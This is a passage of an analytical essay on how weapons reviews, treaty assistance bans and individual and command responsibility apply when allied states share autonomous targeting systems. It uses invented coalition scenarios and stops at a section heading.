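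More autonomy could also weaken the link between a host state and a strike. A remotely operated drone needs the host's relay station while a crew is flying it, but a drone that finds and attacks its own targets might use the relay only at launch, or not at all. The host's contribution could then be too small to meet the first condition, even though nobody was watching the target. But a host that ran the servers used to classify targets would probably have a stronger link to the attack than one that hosted only a relay station.

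### Weapons reviews and shared systems

Reviewing a weapon's legality before anyone uses it could prevent some violations. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

Each state conducts these reviews itself, and its lawyers usually start from what their own forces are about to buy. In the example, A's lawyers would examine software that ranks targets for a person, because A requires a person to approve every engagement. They might reasonably accept many false alarms, or decide that an advisory program is not a weapon. C's lawyers may never have reviewed the radar, which only detects and follows objects. B's lawyers would examine the drone, perhaps after tests with its own camera. All three reviews could be careful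 and correct, yet none would cover a drone that attacks vehicles because A's software labelled a track from C's radar.

B is the obvious state to review the combined system, since it adopts a new means of warfare when it connects its drone to the others' systems. To review it properly, B would need to know how often A's software mistakes buses for trucks and how well C's radar separates vehicles that are close together. The protocol does not oblige A or C to share this information, and companies may regard the test results as trade secrets.

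The number of combinations is another obstacle. A coalition with four types of radar, three classifiers and five weapons has only 12 components, but it can combine them in 4 × 3 × 5 = 60 ways. If engineers release four versions of each classifier in a year, the number rises to 240. Many combinations will behave alike, so lawyers wouldn't need to review all 240. But somebody has to test which ones do, and that is hard to do in advance for a kill web.

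Boutin argues that a state can be responsible before any attack if it fails to ensure, during development or purchase, that an AI system complies with the state's obligations. This would be useful for shared systems because a state responsible for a wrongful act must stop it as well as repair the damage. B might have to disconnect a classifier it had never properly examined, even if no strike had gone wrong. It is less clear how her argument applies to C if C only let B connect to an existing radar, since C bought no new weapon.

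Updates can also make a completed review out of date. The American directive then requires a new senior review, but only for the Pentagon's own systems. If B's drone relies on American software, an update in the United States could change which vehicles the drone attacks, and the directive would not require anyone to review the drone again.

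## Joint operations under treaties that only some allies have joined

Under the general rule on aid or assistance, a state may help an ally do something the state's own rules forbid, as long as the act breaches none of the ally's obligations. As Goddard (2017) explains in *Understanding the Challenge of Legal Interoperability in Coalition Operations*, the same strike can therefore be lawful for one ally and unlawful for another.

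The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty and the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions forbid their members to help anyone, including non-members, do what the treaties prohibit. The United States has joined neither treaty, so allies that have joined have had to work out how much help they can give when American forces might use the banned weapons. Allies would face the same problem if only some of them joined a treaty on autonomous weapons.

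### What counts as helping to lay a mine

Under Article 1 of the Mine Ban Treaty, members must never use, make, store or transfer anti-personnel mines, or "assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do anything the treaty prohibits. The treaty has no clause on joint operations. *Taking the Next Step*, by Jacobs, reports that the International Campaign to Ban Landmines at first called it an open question whether members could lawfully fight alongside a force that used mines.

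Many members of the Mine Ban Treaty settled on the convenient view that "mere participation" in a joint operation is allowed. Human Rights Watch's *The Prohibition on Assistance in the Mine Ban Treaty (Article 1)* (2009) describes an informal understanding of what remains forbidden. Under it, members may not plan the use of mines, agree to rules of engagement that permit it, accept orders to use mines or ask others to use them. They also may not train the users; guard, store or carry the mines; or knowingly gain a military benefit from them.

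National readings differ a good deal from this list. Suppose American engineers lay anti-personnel mines around a hill that an allied company is about to defend:

- Australian soldiers could guard the engineers. Australia's declaration limits "assist" to "actual and direct physical participation" and expressly allows its forces to protect an ally's personnel.
- New Zealand counts guarding the engineers as active assistance, but its soldiers may shelter behind the finished minefield.
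- Norwegian soldiers may shelter there too, but may not repair or extend the minefield.
- British soldiers may not gain any benefit from the mines, according to a 2004 statement by the Ministry of Defence. The ministry added that any interpretation would take account of the realities of the battlefield at the time.
- Brazil would consider the whole operation illegal if the mines gave its own forces a direct military benefit.

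All five countries had accepted the same sentence. These declarations, mostly from 1998 to 2004, are better evidence of what governments intended than of what soldiers did.

Canada's instructions are the most useful to a planner because they distinguish the coalition's acts from those of its individual members. Canada will not agree to rules of engagement or plans that authorise the combined force to use mines, but it accepts that an ally that has not joined the treaty may use them for its own national purposes. A Canadian officer may serve on a multinational planning staff but must not help plan the use of mines, and could be prosecuted in Canada for doing so.

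Foreign stockpiles were harder to deal with because Germany, Japan, Qatar and Britain declared that American mines stored in their countries were outside their jurisdiction or control. When the chairs of a committee of the mine ban treaty proposed a list of forbidden acts in 2004, Germany objected to defining "behavior which it knows it cannot live up to", since its agreements with allied forces limited its power over their depots. A government that hosts an ally's targeting servers could also argue that they are outside its jurisdiction or control.

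### What Article 21 permits and forbids

Cluster munitions scatter many small explosives over a wide area, and those that fail to explode can kill people years later. The Convention on Cluster Munitions bans assistance in nearly the same terms as the mine treaty, and Article 19 allows no reservations, so some governments wanted the treaty itself to cover joint operations. Leaked American cables show that the United States, which stayed out of the negotiations, lobbied its allies on this point. The result was Article 21, whose text is in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2010).

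Under paragraph 3, members and their personnel may engage in "military cooperation and operations" with non-members that might do what the convention prohibits. This permission applies "notwithstanding the provisions of Article 1", which contains the ban on assistance.

Paragraph 4 lists what paragraph 3 does not authorise. A member may not develop, produce or acquire cluster munitions, or itself stockpile, transfer or use them. It also may not "expressly request" their use when the choice of munitions is "within its exclusive control".

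The condition about exclusive control was contentious. According to a statement to Canada's Parliament on openparliament.ca, the drafters chose the words because of what might happen to an individual on the ground. For example, a Canadian patrol under fire may call for an American air strike without being able to decide what the aircraft carries. However, the condition as worded would even let the patrol ask for cluster bombs by name, as long as the Americans still had a say in which bombs to drop.

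In return, paragraphs 1 and 2 oblige members to encourage non-members to join, tell those governments what the treaty requires of members, and make their "best efforts" to discourage non-members from using cluster munitions.

### Whether the clause excuses assistance

Canada treats paragraph 4 as a complete list of what a member may not do in a joint operation. That would allow anything not on the list, such as helping to plan an attack or supplying intelligence for it. Human Rights Watch argues that the list is only illustrative and that the ban on assistance still applies in full. Bonnie Docherty, a researcher there, warned in 2009 that wide loopholes would let members "load and prime the gun" as long as somebody else pulled the trigger (Common Dreams, 2009).

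The Cluster Munition Coalition (2024), an alliance of campaign groups, argues that treaty members must discourage their allies from using cluster munitions, so it would be odd if the same article let them encourage that use. The campaigners accept joint operations but would forbid treaty members to plan cluster munition attacks, train the crews, or store or carry the weapons.

The wording of paragraph 3 is difficult for the campaigners, because "notwithstanding" normally means that a provision prevails over the one it names. The condition about exclusive control is also difficult for them, because the drafters would have had no reason to include it if the ban on assistance already covered every request for cluster munitions. But paragraph 3 permits cooperation with a state that "might" use the weapon, and it does not mention help with the use itself. The broad reading is fairly convincing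 for a patrol that needs air support, but much less so for a training course in dropping cluster bombs, which no joint operation requires.

Governments disagree on this, and more have sided with the campaigners than against them. The Cluster Munition Coalition's *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025* counts at least 38 members and signatories, including Norway, Germany, Belgium and New Zealand, that do not think Article 21 excuses assistance. Australia, Canada, Japan and Britain think it does. France, the Netherlands and Spain accept joint operations but have not specified what help they allow. The countries that read the clause broadly include some of the United States' closest military partners, so the count of 38 overstates how much the narrow reading restrains operations.

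British law makes it a criminal offence to breach the prohibitions in the cluster munitions convention, but gives personnel a defence if they took part in a joint operation with a country that has not joined. In June 2025, a member of the House of Lords asked whether the courts might reject the government's reading and leave soldiers exposed. The minister was satisfied that they would not, according to Hansard's *Cluster Munitions Convention* (2025), and said British forces had operated with all their allies since 2010, including in combat. When asked whether Britain had formally urged its closest allies to join, he replied "Absolutely" but gave no example.

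Australia's law has a similar exception. The Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor records campaigners' complaints that it lets Australian troops help plan cluster munition attacks and provide logistics or intelligence for them. Of these, intelligence matters most for shared targeting, because an Australian analyst could pass on the coordinates for a strike that Australian pilots are barred from carrying out.

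Norway, which wants the ban on assistance to apply in full, obtains a written condition under the Mine Ban Treaty before it places forces under a non-member's command. The commander then knows about the limit before the operation begins. Other countries could copy this procedure.

A state that reads a treaty narrowly may not follow that reading in practice. German law forbids anyone to move cluster munitions through the country. In July 2024, a German television programme reported that American cluster shells from a US base at Miesau had crossed Germany and Poland on their way to Ukraine, and a US Army spokesperson confirmed it. German officials said they could not confirm that the shells had been there.

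Members of the convention have a better record of following it themselves than of influencing their allies. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports no confirmed use of cluster munitions by a member since 2008, although governments that wanted to keep the weapon were less likely to join. The leaders of more than 22 countries, including Britain, Canada and Australia, expressed concern about American transfers to Ukraine. The United States nevertheless announced seven transfers between July 2023 and October 2024, and in 2026 the United States and Turkey disclosed plans for more.

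Article 21 has also made some members more reluctant to criticise the use of cluster munitions. Before a review conference in 2021, Australia, Canada, Japan, Britain and Lithuania cited it when they argued against condemning all new use. A July 2026 draft for the next review conference again condemned use "by any actor" (Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2026).

### Allies that leave

Lithuania became the first country to leave the cluster munitions convention in March 2025. Five European members then began to leave the Mine Ban Treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania filed notices on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August, according to Human Rights Watch (2025). Each notice takes effect after six months, so the Baltic states left on 27 December. MAG, a mine-clearance charity, expected Finland to follow on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. Euromaidan Press' *Ban lifted*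 reported that Finland's exit had taken effect and that its forces would gradually begin training conscripts to use mines. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls these exits the most from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

All five governments cited the threat from Russia. They had reason to act early, because a member that is at war when the six-month notice period ends cannot leave until the war is over. Ukraine, which is at war, argues instead that it can "suspend" some of its obligations. UN News (2025) reported that the campaigners who monitor the treaty dispute this.

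The withdrawals create new legal differences inside NATO units. Canada, for example, leads the NATO brigade in Latvia. Under the instructions Canada described in 2001, a combined force under Canadian command may not use anti-personnel mines. If those instructions still apply, Latvia would have to lay its mines under national command, and the Canadian commander would have to manoeuvre around minefields that the brigade's staff could not plan.

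A clause on joint operations would probably not have kept these countries in the Mine Ban Treaty, because they wanted the option of using mines themselves. Lithuania left the Convention on Cluster Munitions even though Article 21 allows members to conduct joint operations with non-members.

### From the choice of munitions to the choice of settings

A cluster munition is defined by its physical properties. It releases explosive submunitions that each weigh less than 20 kilograms, so an inspector can open the casing, then count and weigh them. Its classification doesn't change between loading and impact, and unexploded submunitions on the ground can help investigators identify the weapon.

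The convention does not ban a munition with fewer than ten submunitions if each submunition weighs more than four kilograms, is designed to "detect and engage a single target object", and can destroy and deactivate itself. The exemption therefore depends partly on the submunitions finding their own targets, and a state that requires a person to approve every engagement might have to reject the weapon for that reason.

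A future treaty might allow its members to use an armed drone when a crew approves each attack, but forbid them to use the same drone when it attacks people by itself. The "choice of munitions" then becomes a choice of settings, target lists and data, and several allies may share that choice.

Suppose State C, which never lets machines attack people, joins a treaty with that rule, while State B stays out. C's officer asks B to attack some fighters on a ridge. B's drone can wait for its crew's approval or attack by itself, and the officer leaves that decision to B. This resembles the patrol that calls for air support. But if the enemy is jamming the radio link, the drone can attack only by itself. If C's officer knows this, asking for a strike within five minutes amounts to choosing the forbidden setting, even though the officer never mentions it and B formally makes the choice.

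Target lists cause a similar problem. If a coalition staff officer adds "armed men" to a list that previously contained only vehicles, a permitted weapon becomes forbidden even though the drone itself hasn't changed. Sensor data can matter as much as the list. A drone that is allowed to attack only unoccupied vehicles needs a sensor that can tell whether anyone is inside, which C's radar cannot do.

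B chooses the setting, A's engineers choose the classification threshold, and a multinational staff chooses the list, so nobody has exclusive control. If drafters copied paragraph 4 word for word, its ban on requests would almost never apply, because it depends on exclusive control. They could instead base the ban on whether the member chose the forbidden setting, had the power to refuse it, or knew that its request left no alternative.

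### What a clause for autonomous weapons could contain

The December 2025 draft from the UN expert group, the GGE on LAWS, has no provision on assistance or joint operations. The two nearest provisions would have states refrain from transferring autonomous weapons that nobody can use lawfully, and suppress violations committed by people, or on territory, under their jurisdiction. The second might require a host government to act if an ally ran an unlawful attack from a base on its territory. Neither covers help with an attack that is lawful for the ally.

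The report the group adopted in September 2026 does not seem to add such a rule. Human Rights Watch (2026) criticises several deletions from the text, including the references to traceability. That deletion could matter here because a change of setting leaves no duds on the ground as evidence, so an ally would need the weapon's records to find out which setting its partner had used.

The ICRC (2026) wants a binding instrument to prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly. The table shows what C could do if it accepted that rule and B did not, assuming B's attacks are otherwise lawful.

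| What C does | No rule on assistance | Ban on assistance, no clause | Ban with Article 21, read broadly | Ban with a clause about settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serves in the same operation as B | Allowed | Allowed, if members accept "mere participation" | Allowed | Allowed |
| Shares a general radar picture | Allowed | Disputed | Allowed | Allowed, with conditions |
| Feeds its radar to a drone that it knows is set to attack people | Allowed | Probably forbidden | Probably allowed | Forbidden |
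| Asks B to use that setting | Probably allowed | Forbidden | Allowed unless C alone controls the setting | Forbidden |
| Has its own officer select that setting | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

A clause about settings could start from the permission in Article 21(3) of the Convention on Cluster Munitions, so that members could still serve in operations and headquarters with non-members. It could forbid a member's personnel to select a prohibited setting, add people to the target list of a weapon in that setting, or request an attack that they know requires it. Members would also have to tell their allies about these limits before an operation, as Article 21 requires for cluster munitions, and to ask for records of how the allies used the members' data.

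The rule on data would be the hardest part to draft. If it covered only direct connections between a sensor and a weapon, allies could avoid it by first sending the track through a shared program. If it covered every track that might reach a forbidden weapon, C would have to leave the common air picture, which also warns everyone about incoming missiles. A reasonable compromise would let C share the general picture on condition that B does not use it to attack people in the forbidden setting. C would have to cut off the direct feed if it learned B was breaking the condition.

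Governments may object to so much detail. When the committee chairs proposed their list of forbidden acts under the Mine Ban Treaty in 2004, Japan replied that new requirements would stop some countries from joining, and that "a certain degree of abstraction is indispensable". Vague wording helped countries with different alliances accept the same treaties, but it also left Australian and New Zealand soldiers with opposite instructions about guarding the same engineers. Programmers also cannot build a data filter around a word whose meaning their governments have not settled.

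## Personal responsibility and the places where it is lost

Even if all three allies accepted a clause about settings, B's drone could destroy a truck full of farm workers. Investigators would then have to work out who, if anyone, was to blame. When they fail, commentators tend to say that accountability has disappeared. This can mean four different things: nobody deserves blame, many people each deserve a little, the person who deserves it is out of reach, or the blame falls on someone who had little control.

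### Four kinds of failure

A responsibility gap exists when nobody has enough control over what a machine does to take responsibility for it. The idea comes from *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), which starts from the principle that we may justly blame people only for what they control. Control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely among suitable alternatives. The operator of an ordinary machine has control because the manual sets out what the machine will do. If a machine keeps learning in use, its behaviour may no longer match the manual. Matthias gives the example of a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. Nobody ordered that, and the manufacturer could not have predicted it, because the lift had changed its own settings.

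Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, an article with the same title as Article 36's later paper, applied the problem to weapons. He imagined an uncrewed aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms, and considered three candidates for blame:

- The programmers may have warned buyers about the weapon's limits, and they cannot predict the choices of a system built to make its own.
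- The commanding officer accepted a risk, as with artillery shells that may land off target. But the more the weapon really chooses its targets, the less fair it is to blame the officer for its choices.
- Nobody can punish the machine, because it cannot suffer.

Sparrow holds that a war is just only if someone can answer for each death, so he concludes that it would be unethical to use machines with something like reasons of their own as weapons. He concedes that the weapons of 2007 were still comparable to artillery. B's drone is probably also closer to artillery than to those machines.

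Suppose A's classifier keeps learning from C's radar, and the two together begin to mistake buses for trucks. The coalition has a responsibility gap in Matthias's sense if no test the allies could reasonably have run would have revealed the problem. If somebody skipped an obvious test, there is no gap, because that person can be blamed.

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), he gives the usual test for individual blame, which is that the person's act or omission was a cause of the outcome and the person did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Many people may meet this test in a case of many hands, but their fair shares of blame still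 add up to far less than the harm.

Military decisions involve many people. In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) cite a count of 24 stages between the political decision to go to war and the execution of an attack. In an invented coalition case, a mission has a 1 per cent chance of hitting a civilian vehicle if everyone takes full care. A technician from partner C postpones a radar calibration, an engineer from partner A lowers a threshold, a staff officer adds a vehicle type to the target list, and partner B's officer extends the flight by ten minutes. Each shortcut alone would double the risk to 2 per cent, but all four together raise it to 16 per cent. Each person can truthfully say that their shortcut alone would have added one percentage point, but those admissions account for only 4 of the 15 points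 by which the risk rose.

Sometimes one person is plainly to blame, but no court or inquiry can hold that person to account, or the inquiry chooses not to. Thompson's example is the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, which interviewed hundreds of people, wrote 567 pages and declined to judge any individual. One of its chairs explained that a list of "bad actors" would have broken up the commission. In a coalition, the obstacle may be a national border. Suppose an engineer in A hid test results that showed the software mislabelling buses. B's investigators cannot summon the engineer, A's government will not release the files, and C does not know that the tests took place.

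Blame can also fall on the person nearest the machine. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technological system. One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators, who had no direct reading of the water level, misread the signs they had and shut off the emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing. This made the accident worse, but the designers had given them a poor control room, and managers had ignored repeated trouble with clogged filters. Less than two weeks after the accident, the Los Angeles Times blamed "human error" in a front-page headline.

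In a coalition, a reviewer from State A might have to approve twelve interceptions in a minute, with five seconds for each. If one of the twelve objects is a friendly helicopter, the log will show that A's reviewer pressed "approve". It may not show that B's staff set the pace or that C's radar crew had labelled the helicopter hostile. Governments may find it easier to blame a foreign operator than their own engineers, though the British inquiry into the Tornado's loss did not single out the American Patriot crew.

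Some philosophers use "responsibility gap" to cover more than cases where nobody can be blamed. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) adopts a scheme by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci that includes cases where nobody can explain a decision or nobody is in a position to prevent harm. The broader term is convenient, but it can obscure which problem needs fixing. For example, if an ally is withholding the explanation for a decision, the families need access to its files more than a new theory of blame.

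### Tracking, tracing and whose reasons count

Some philosophers think the whole purpose of meaningful human control is to prevent responsibility gaps. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) describes it as the right kind of control for doing so. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven, 2018) gives the most influential account of what that requires and sets two conditions.

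The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. If a commander wants to destroy a building because it stores ammunition, the weapon should hold fire when the building turns out to be a clinic. The weapon can meet this condition without anyone steering it. According to *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, tracking depends on how far the machine's behaviour changes when its controllers' reasons change.

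Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven's tracing condition requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use to understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately blame him or her for those effects.

Tracking depends on whose reasons are relevant, and someone has to decide that before anybody can build the system. *Many roads lead to Rome and the Artificial Intelligence only shows me one road*, an interview study of doctors' attitudes to diagnostic software, makes this point about medicine, where doctors and patients may want different things. In the coalition, the partners' reasons conflict as soon as the truck appears. B wants to destroy it before it leaves the area, A wants a person to look at it first, and C does not want a machine to kill the driver, so the drone cannot satisfy all three.

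If only the designated controller's reasons count, the drone passes the tracking test because it did what B's officer wanted. This standard is easy to meet, but it ignores A's and C's limits. Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven also count designers' reasons, which brings in A's engineers but still leaves out C, whose radar crew neither designed nor deployed the drone.

Counting everyone's reasons and following the most cautious can also harm people, though it seems fairer. If the truck is carrying rockets to fire at a village, B's reason for haste is also a moral one, because villagers may die during the wait for A's reviewer.

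The allies share some reasons, because the law of war binds them all. A drone that cannot respond to signs that a truck is civilian fails the tracking condition for A, B and C alike. Beyond that minimum, it makes more sense to assess meaningful control separately for each state than for the coalition as a whole, because the same drone can be under B's meaningful control and outside A's. In that case, A's government cannot rely on B's promise of "meaningful human control" to satisfy A's own rule, even when B keeps the promise.

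The tracing condition raises a different difficulty, because the understanding it requires may be split between two people. B's officer knows that people will blame whoever launched the drone, but may not know how often A's software is wrong. A's engineer knows how often the software is wrong, but may believe that a reviewer checks every result, as A's rule requires, and so may not expect blame for an unreviewed attack. Because the condition is worded "in a position to understand", B's officer could still meet it if the officer could have read the test report, but not if A keeps the report secret.

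Kate Devitt's chapter, also called *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes a way to give one person that understanding. Her "advance control directives" are modelled on advance care directives, in which patients record the treatment they want in case they later cannot decide. Before deployment, commanders would work with the weapon in trials and simulations, which would slow down its fast decisions and speed up its slow ones so that people could follow them. The commanders would then authorise its future actions in writing. For B's officer, the simulations would have to include A's software and C's radar, since practice with the drone alone would teach the officer little about how the three work together.

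The UN expert group's draft seems to assume a single chain of command. Stop Killer Robots, in its March statement to the group, *Box V* (2026), welcomed the draft's recognition that responsibility cannot pass to machines. The campaign also quoted the draft's reference to a "chain of human command and control" and insisted that such chains must always be human. A coalition can meet that demand with three separate chains, even if the crucial knowledge is in one and the weapon is in another.

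### What a criminal court would need

Convicting someone of an unlawful attack requires more than moral blame. Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022) explain in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* that a prosecutor must prove that the person's conduct seriously violated the law of war, that the person had a guilty state of mind, and that he or she took part in a way the law recognises. The state of mind is usually the hardest of these to prove if a machine chose the target.

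B's officer, the obvious suspect, would be guilty of a war crime if he or she sent the drone to kill farm workers or was practically certain that it would kill them. The law is less clear if the officer knew of a serious risk and took it. Additional Protocol I covers attacks committed "wilfully", which the Red Cross and international tribunals take to include recklessness. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, requires an intentional attack, and many scholars think recklessness is not enough. Neither mere carelessness nor a failure to take precautions is a war crime under either treaty, though some countries punish such conduct under their own criminal law or military discipline. Officers from different allied countries may therefore face different charges for the same decision.

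The number of vehicles the drone attacks could also matter. In the invented valley, 95 of the 140 vehicles that A's software flags at the lower threshold are civilian, so one attack has about a 68 per cent chance of hitting a civilian vehicle. If B's officer knows this, allowing even one attack looks like recklessness. If the drone attacks five flagged vehicles during its half hour, the chance that at least one is civilian exceeds 99 per cent, and a prosecutor could call that practical certainty. Whether the International Criminal Court could convict the officer might therefore depend on the old question of whether the half hour counts as one attack or several. If A never disclosed the error rate, the officer's only fault may be failing to ask for it.

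Bo and colleagues say that users of a weapon may generally assume that people earlier in the process tested it in good faith. Users' disregard for the limits in its manual can be evidence of what they knew or intended. Both ideas apply more easily within one army than in a coalition, where B's officer may have no manual for A's software, or may have one written for staff who review every result.

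It is also unclear whether someone who fails to stop an unlawful attack has committed a war crime. Suppose an analyst from A sees on a shared screen that the truck is full of people, but only B's officer can recall the drone. It would be wrong for the analyst to say nothing, but a court would probably first have to find that the analyst had a legal duty to speak up, and A's and B's rules may differ on that.

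A's engineers could face a charge of aiding and abetting. Under the Rome Statute, the helper must act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime, and an engineer who wants the software to find military trucks is unlikely to have that purpose. International tribunals have generally required only that the helper know the help assists a crime, but the help must also have a substantial effect. An engineer who finished work before the war began may fall outside the law of war crimes.

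There must also be a crime to assist. If B's officer made an honest mistake, neither A's engineer nor C's radar crew has aided a war crime, even if the engineer knew the error rate and the officer did not. An engineer who wanted the farm workers dead could be guilty of committing the crime through the innocent officer, but this is much rarer.

### The general who cannot punish

Command responsibility makes superiors criminally responsible for their subordinates' war crimes if they failed to prevent or punish them. Lawyers often propose it as the answer to responsibility gaps because it does not require the commander to have intended the crimes. Under the Rome Statute, it is enough that a military commander should have known about the crimes and failed to take "all necessary and reasonable measures" within his or her power.

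A's general has operational control over B's drone squadron but cannot court-martial B's officer, because discipline stays with the troops' own nation. This lack of disciplinary power is not necessarily a defence. The usual test of command is the actual ability to influence what subordinates do, and the general can stop giving the squadron missions or disconnect the drone from the coalition's target list. The statute also mentions submitting the matter to the competent authorities, and a general who cannot punish the officer can still report the officer to B's national commander in writing and keep a copy.

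Courts take the practical limits on commanders seriously. In 2018 the International Criminal Court's appeal judges acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader, partly because the trial judges had not properly considered the limits he faced in commanding troops in another country. A coalition general who promptly reported an incident involving a partner's troops could make a stronger case, since Bemba's troops were his own.

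B's national commander has the power to punish but may have had no part in the mission and may never have seen A's error rates. In a single army, the same chain of command usually assigns missions and punishes misconduct, though different people may do each. In the coalition, the general controls the missions and B controls the punishment, so a report of misconduct has to cross from one national chain to another. Every party to the Geneva Conventions must also search for people suspected of grave breaches, the most serious violations, and try them or hand them over, whatever their nationality. A could therefore have a duty to prosecute B's officer, although as an ally it would have strong diplomatic reasons to leave the case to B.

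Command responsibility does not fill a true gap, however, because it applies only when a subordinate has committed a crime. If the farm workers died because of an honest mistake, the general has no crime to prevent or punish. Some lawyers would count the weapon itself as a subordinate, but this is hard to reconcile with the UN group's principle that accountability cannot pass to machines, and a court could hardly find that a drone had criminal intent.

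The standard of what a commander should have known could still be demanding. Some lawyers argue that commanders are negligent if they fail to install an available software update that they know would make a weapon more accurate. In the coalition, A's general may know about an update that only B can install. The general could still refuse to use the drone until B has installed it.

### Whether coalitions create a new gap

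Oktenli thinks coalitions add a new problem, because nobody settles in advance whether command responsibility lies with the firing state, the state that supplied the data or the commander who set the threshold. Only the commander could bear it in criminal law, because states do not stand trial for war crimes. But he is right that each of them can blame the other two if there is no agreed answer.

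*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) divides the general debate into fatalists, who think responsibility gaps are impossible to close, and deflationists, who think existing institutions can cope. Some deflationists say whoever launches the weapon always answers for it. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) argues that a commander who chooses to activate an autonomous weapon has control and can foresee that it may make mistakes. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, would solve the problem within the military chain of command. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of sufficiently high standing accept responsibility in advance for whatever the weapon does.

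Others would hold whole governments or the coalition responsible. A government can pay compensation and change procedures on a scale that no captain can. Holding it responsible is also probably the best answer to a true gap in responsibility. Matthias observes that when an accident is nobody's fault, society spreads the cost through taxes and insurance. Thompson accepts sanctions on organisations but objects to relying on them alone, because careless and careful officials are then treated the same and have less reason to take care.

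**The state that fired.** The argument about the start button applies well to B's officer, who chose to launch a weapon that would pick its own targets. It justifies blaming the officer for taking that risk, but not for each death as if the officer had chosen it. If A gave B a false error rate, even that blame may be unfair. In practice, the side that fired is not always held responsible. After Kunduz, German prosecutors investigated their own colonel rather than the American pilots. Holding B's government responsible would help the farm workers' families more than imprisoning a captain, but it would not show B's other officers what they should have checked.

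An argument that blames only the person who launched the strike would excuse C's radar crew, whose data cued it. That is fair if the crew sent an accurate track and disclosed its limits, but not if they knew the radar was merging separate vehicles into one and kept sending data. They might reply that another ally's radar would have supplied the same track, but Thompson rejects this kind of excuse because every other radar crew could use it too, and nobody would be responsible. Collective responsibility fits C better than it fits B, since perhaps no single operator in C did much wrong. But if C's treasury just pays compensation, nobody in C has to find out who ignored the fault.

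**The commander who set the threshold** may affect hundreds of attacks without knowing about any of them. In the valley, lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 adds 15 military vehicles and 85 civilian ones to the list. If the drone attacks everything on the list, that choice is as serious as a launch, and blaming only B's officer would ignore it. Schulzke's solution doesn't help much, because the commander may be in A's chain of command and the officer in B's. A senior officer could accept responsibility in advance for both, but that would be an odd promise to make about software that his or her government is not allowed to inspect. Without the power to refuse the mission, even a senior officer would be taking the blame for something he or she couldn't control. Collective responsibility would spread the blame for one identifiable choice over thousands of people who had no part in it.

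If the threshold was sensible for A's own use, the decisive mistake was to connect B's drone to A's list, and Oktenli's three candidates don't clearly include the person who approved the connection. Thompson would probably start with that approval, because he argues that officials are responsible for defects in an organisation's design if they had the knowledge and power to fix them. He also argues that organisations should appoint overseers in advance who can be blamed for failing to fix such defects. An overseer should be independent and well informed, which is difficult in one organisation and harder in a coalition, because the people who know A's software best work for A.

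Coalitions seldom create a gap in Matthias's strict sense. Usually, the people who know how a system fails and the people who can stop it belong to different countries. The result is more often a problem of many hands, or a case in which someone is to blame but no court can try them. A strict gap is still possible if every ally tested its own part, asked the others sensible questions and could not have foreseen how the parts would behave together. After the first such accident, allies would find it much harder to claim a strict gap, because they would know that they had to test the parts together.

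### Leak points in the targeting chain

Bo and colleagues expect digital logs to help investigators, although even a complete log may not explain why opaque software assigned a label. A log that records only the final approval could make matters worse by leading investigators to put all the blame on the person who gave it. The table lists the points in the targeting chain where investigators could lose track of who was responsible, and the records they would need.

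| Step | How responsibility can be lost | Record needed | Likely holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the mission | Each ally tests its own part, and nobody approves the combination | Who approved the connection, for which uses, and after which joint tests | Coalition headquarters |
| Find | A known radar fault merges separate vehicles | Original radar data, calibration history and fault reports | C |
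| Fix | The software mislabels a vehicle, and nobody knows who chose the threshold | Software version, score and threshold; who set the threshold, and for what use | A |
| Track | Sensors switch to a different vehicle after staff have identified the first | Times of handovers, gaps in the track and the last firm identification | B and C |
| Target | The approving officer sees only a label or has only seconds, or an ally's objection goes missing | What the officer approved, saw and could have asked for; time available; caveats and objections | B and coalition headquarters |
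| Engage | The drone attacks in an unexpected setting, or each ally assumes another will stop it | Setting, area and time limit; the drone's images; state of the radio link; who could recall it | B |
| Exploit | A second strike relies on the first mistaken identification | The source of the second target, linked to the first target's file | B and coalition headquarters |
| Assess | B finds no civilian harm, and A and C never hear otherwise | Video, casualty reports and proof that A and C received them | B |
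| Investigation | The suspect or the evidence is in another country | Which state has jurisdiction, what it asked its allies for, and their replies | National prosecutors and military police |

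## Ways to combine different national limits

Before an attack, allies have to settle whose limit on autonomy applies to the radars, software and weapons they share. The US Air Force's headquarters still lists this as an open research question. In Air University's *Autonomous Systems, National ROE, and Legal Frameworks in Coalition Mosaic Warfare*, it asks how a force that keeps recombining sensors and weapons from several countries could respect their different rules of engagement "without degrading tactical agility". Allies have five broad options.

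### Five arrangements

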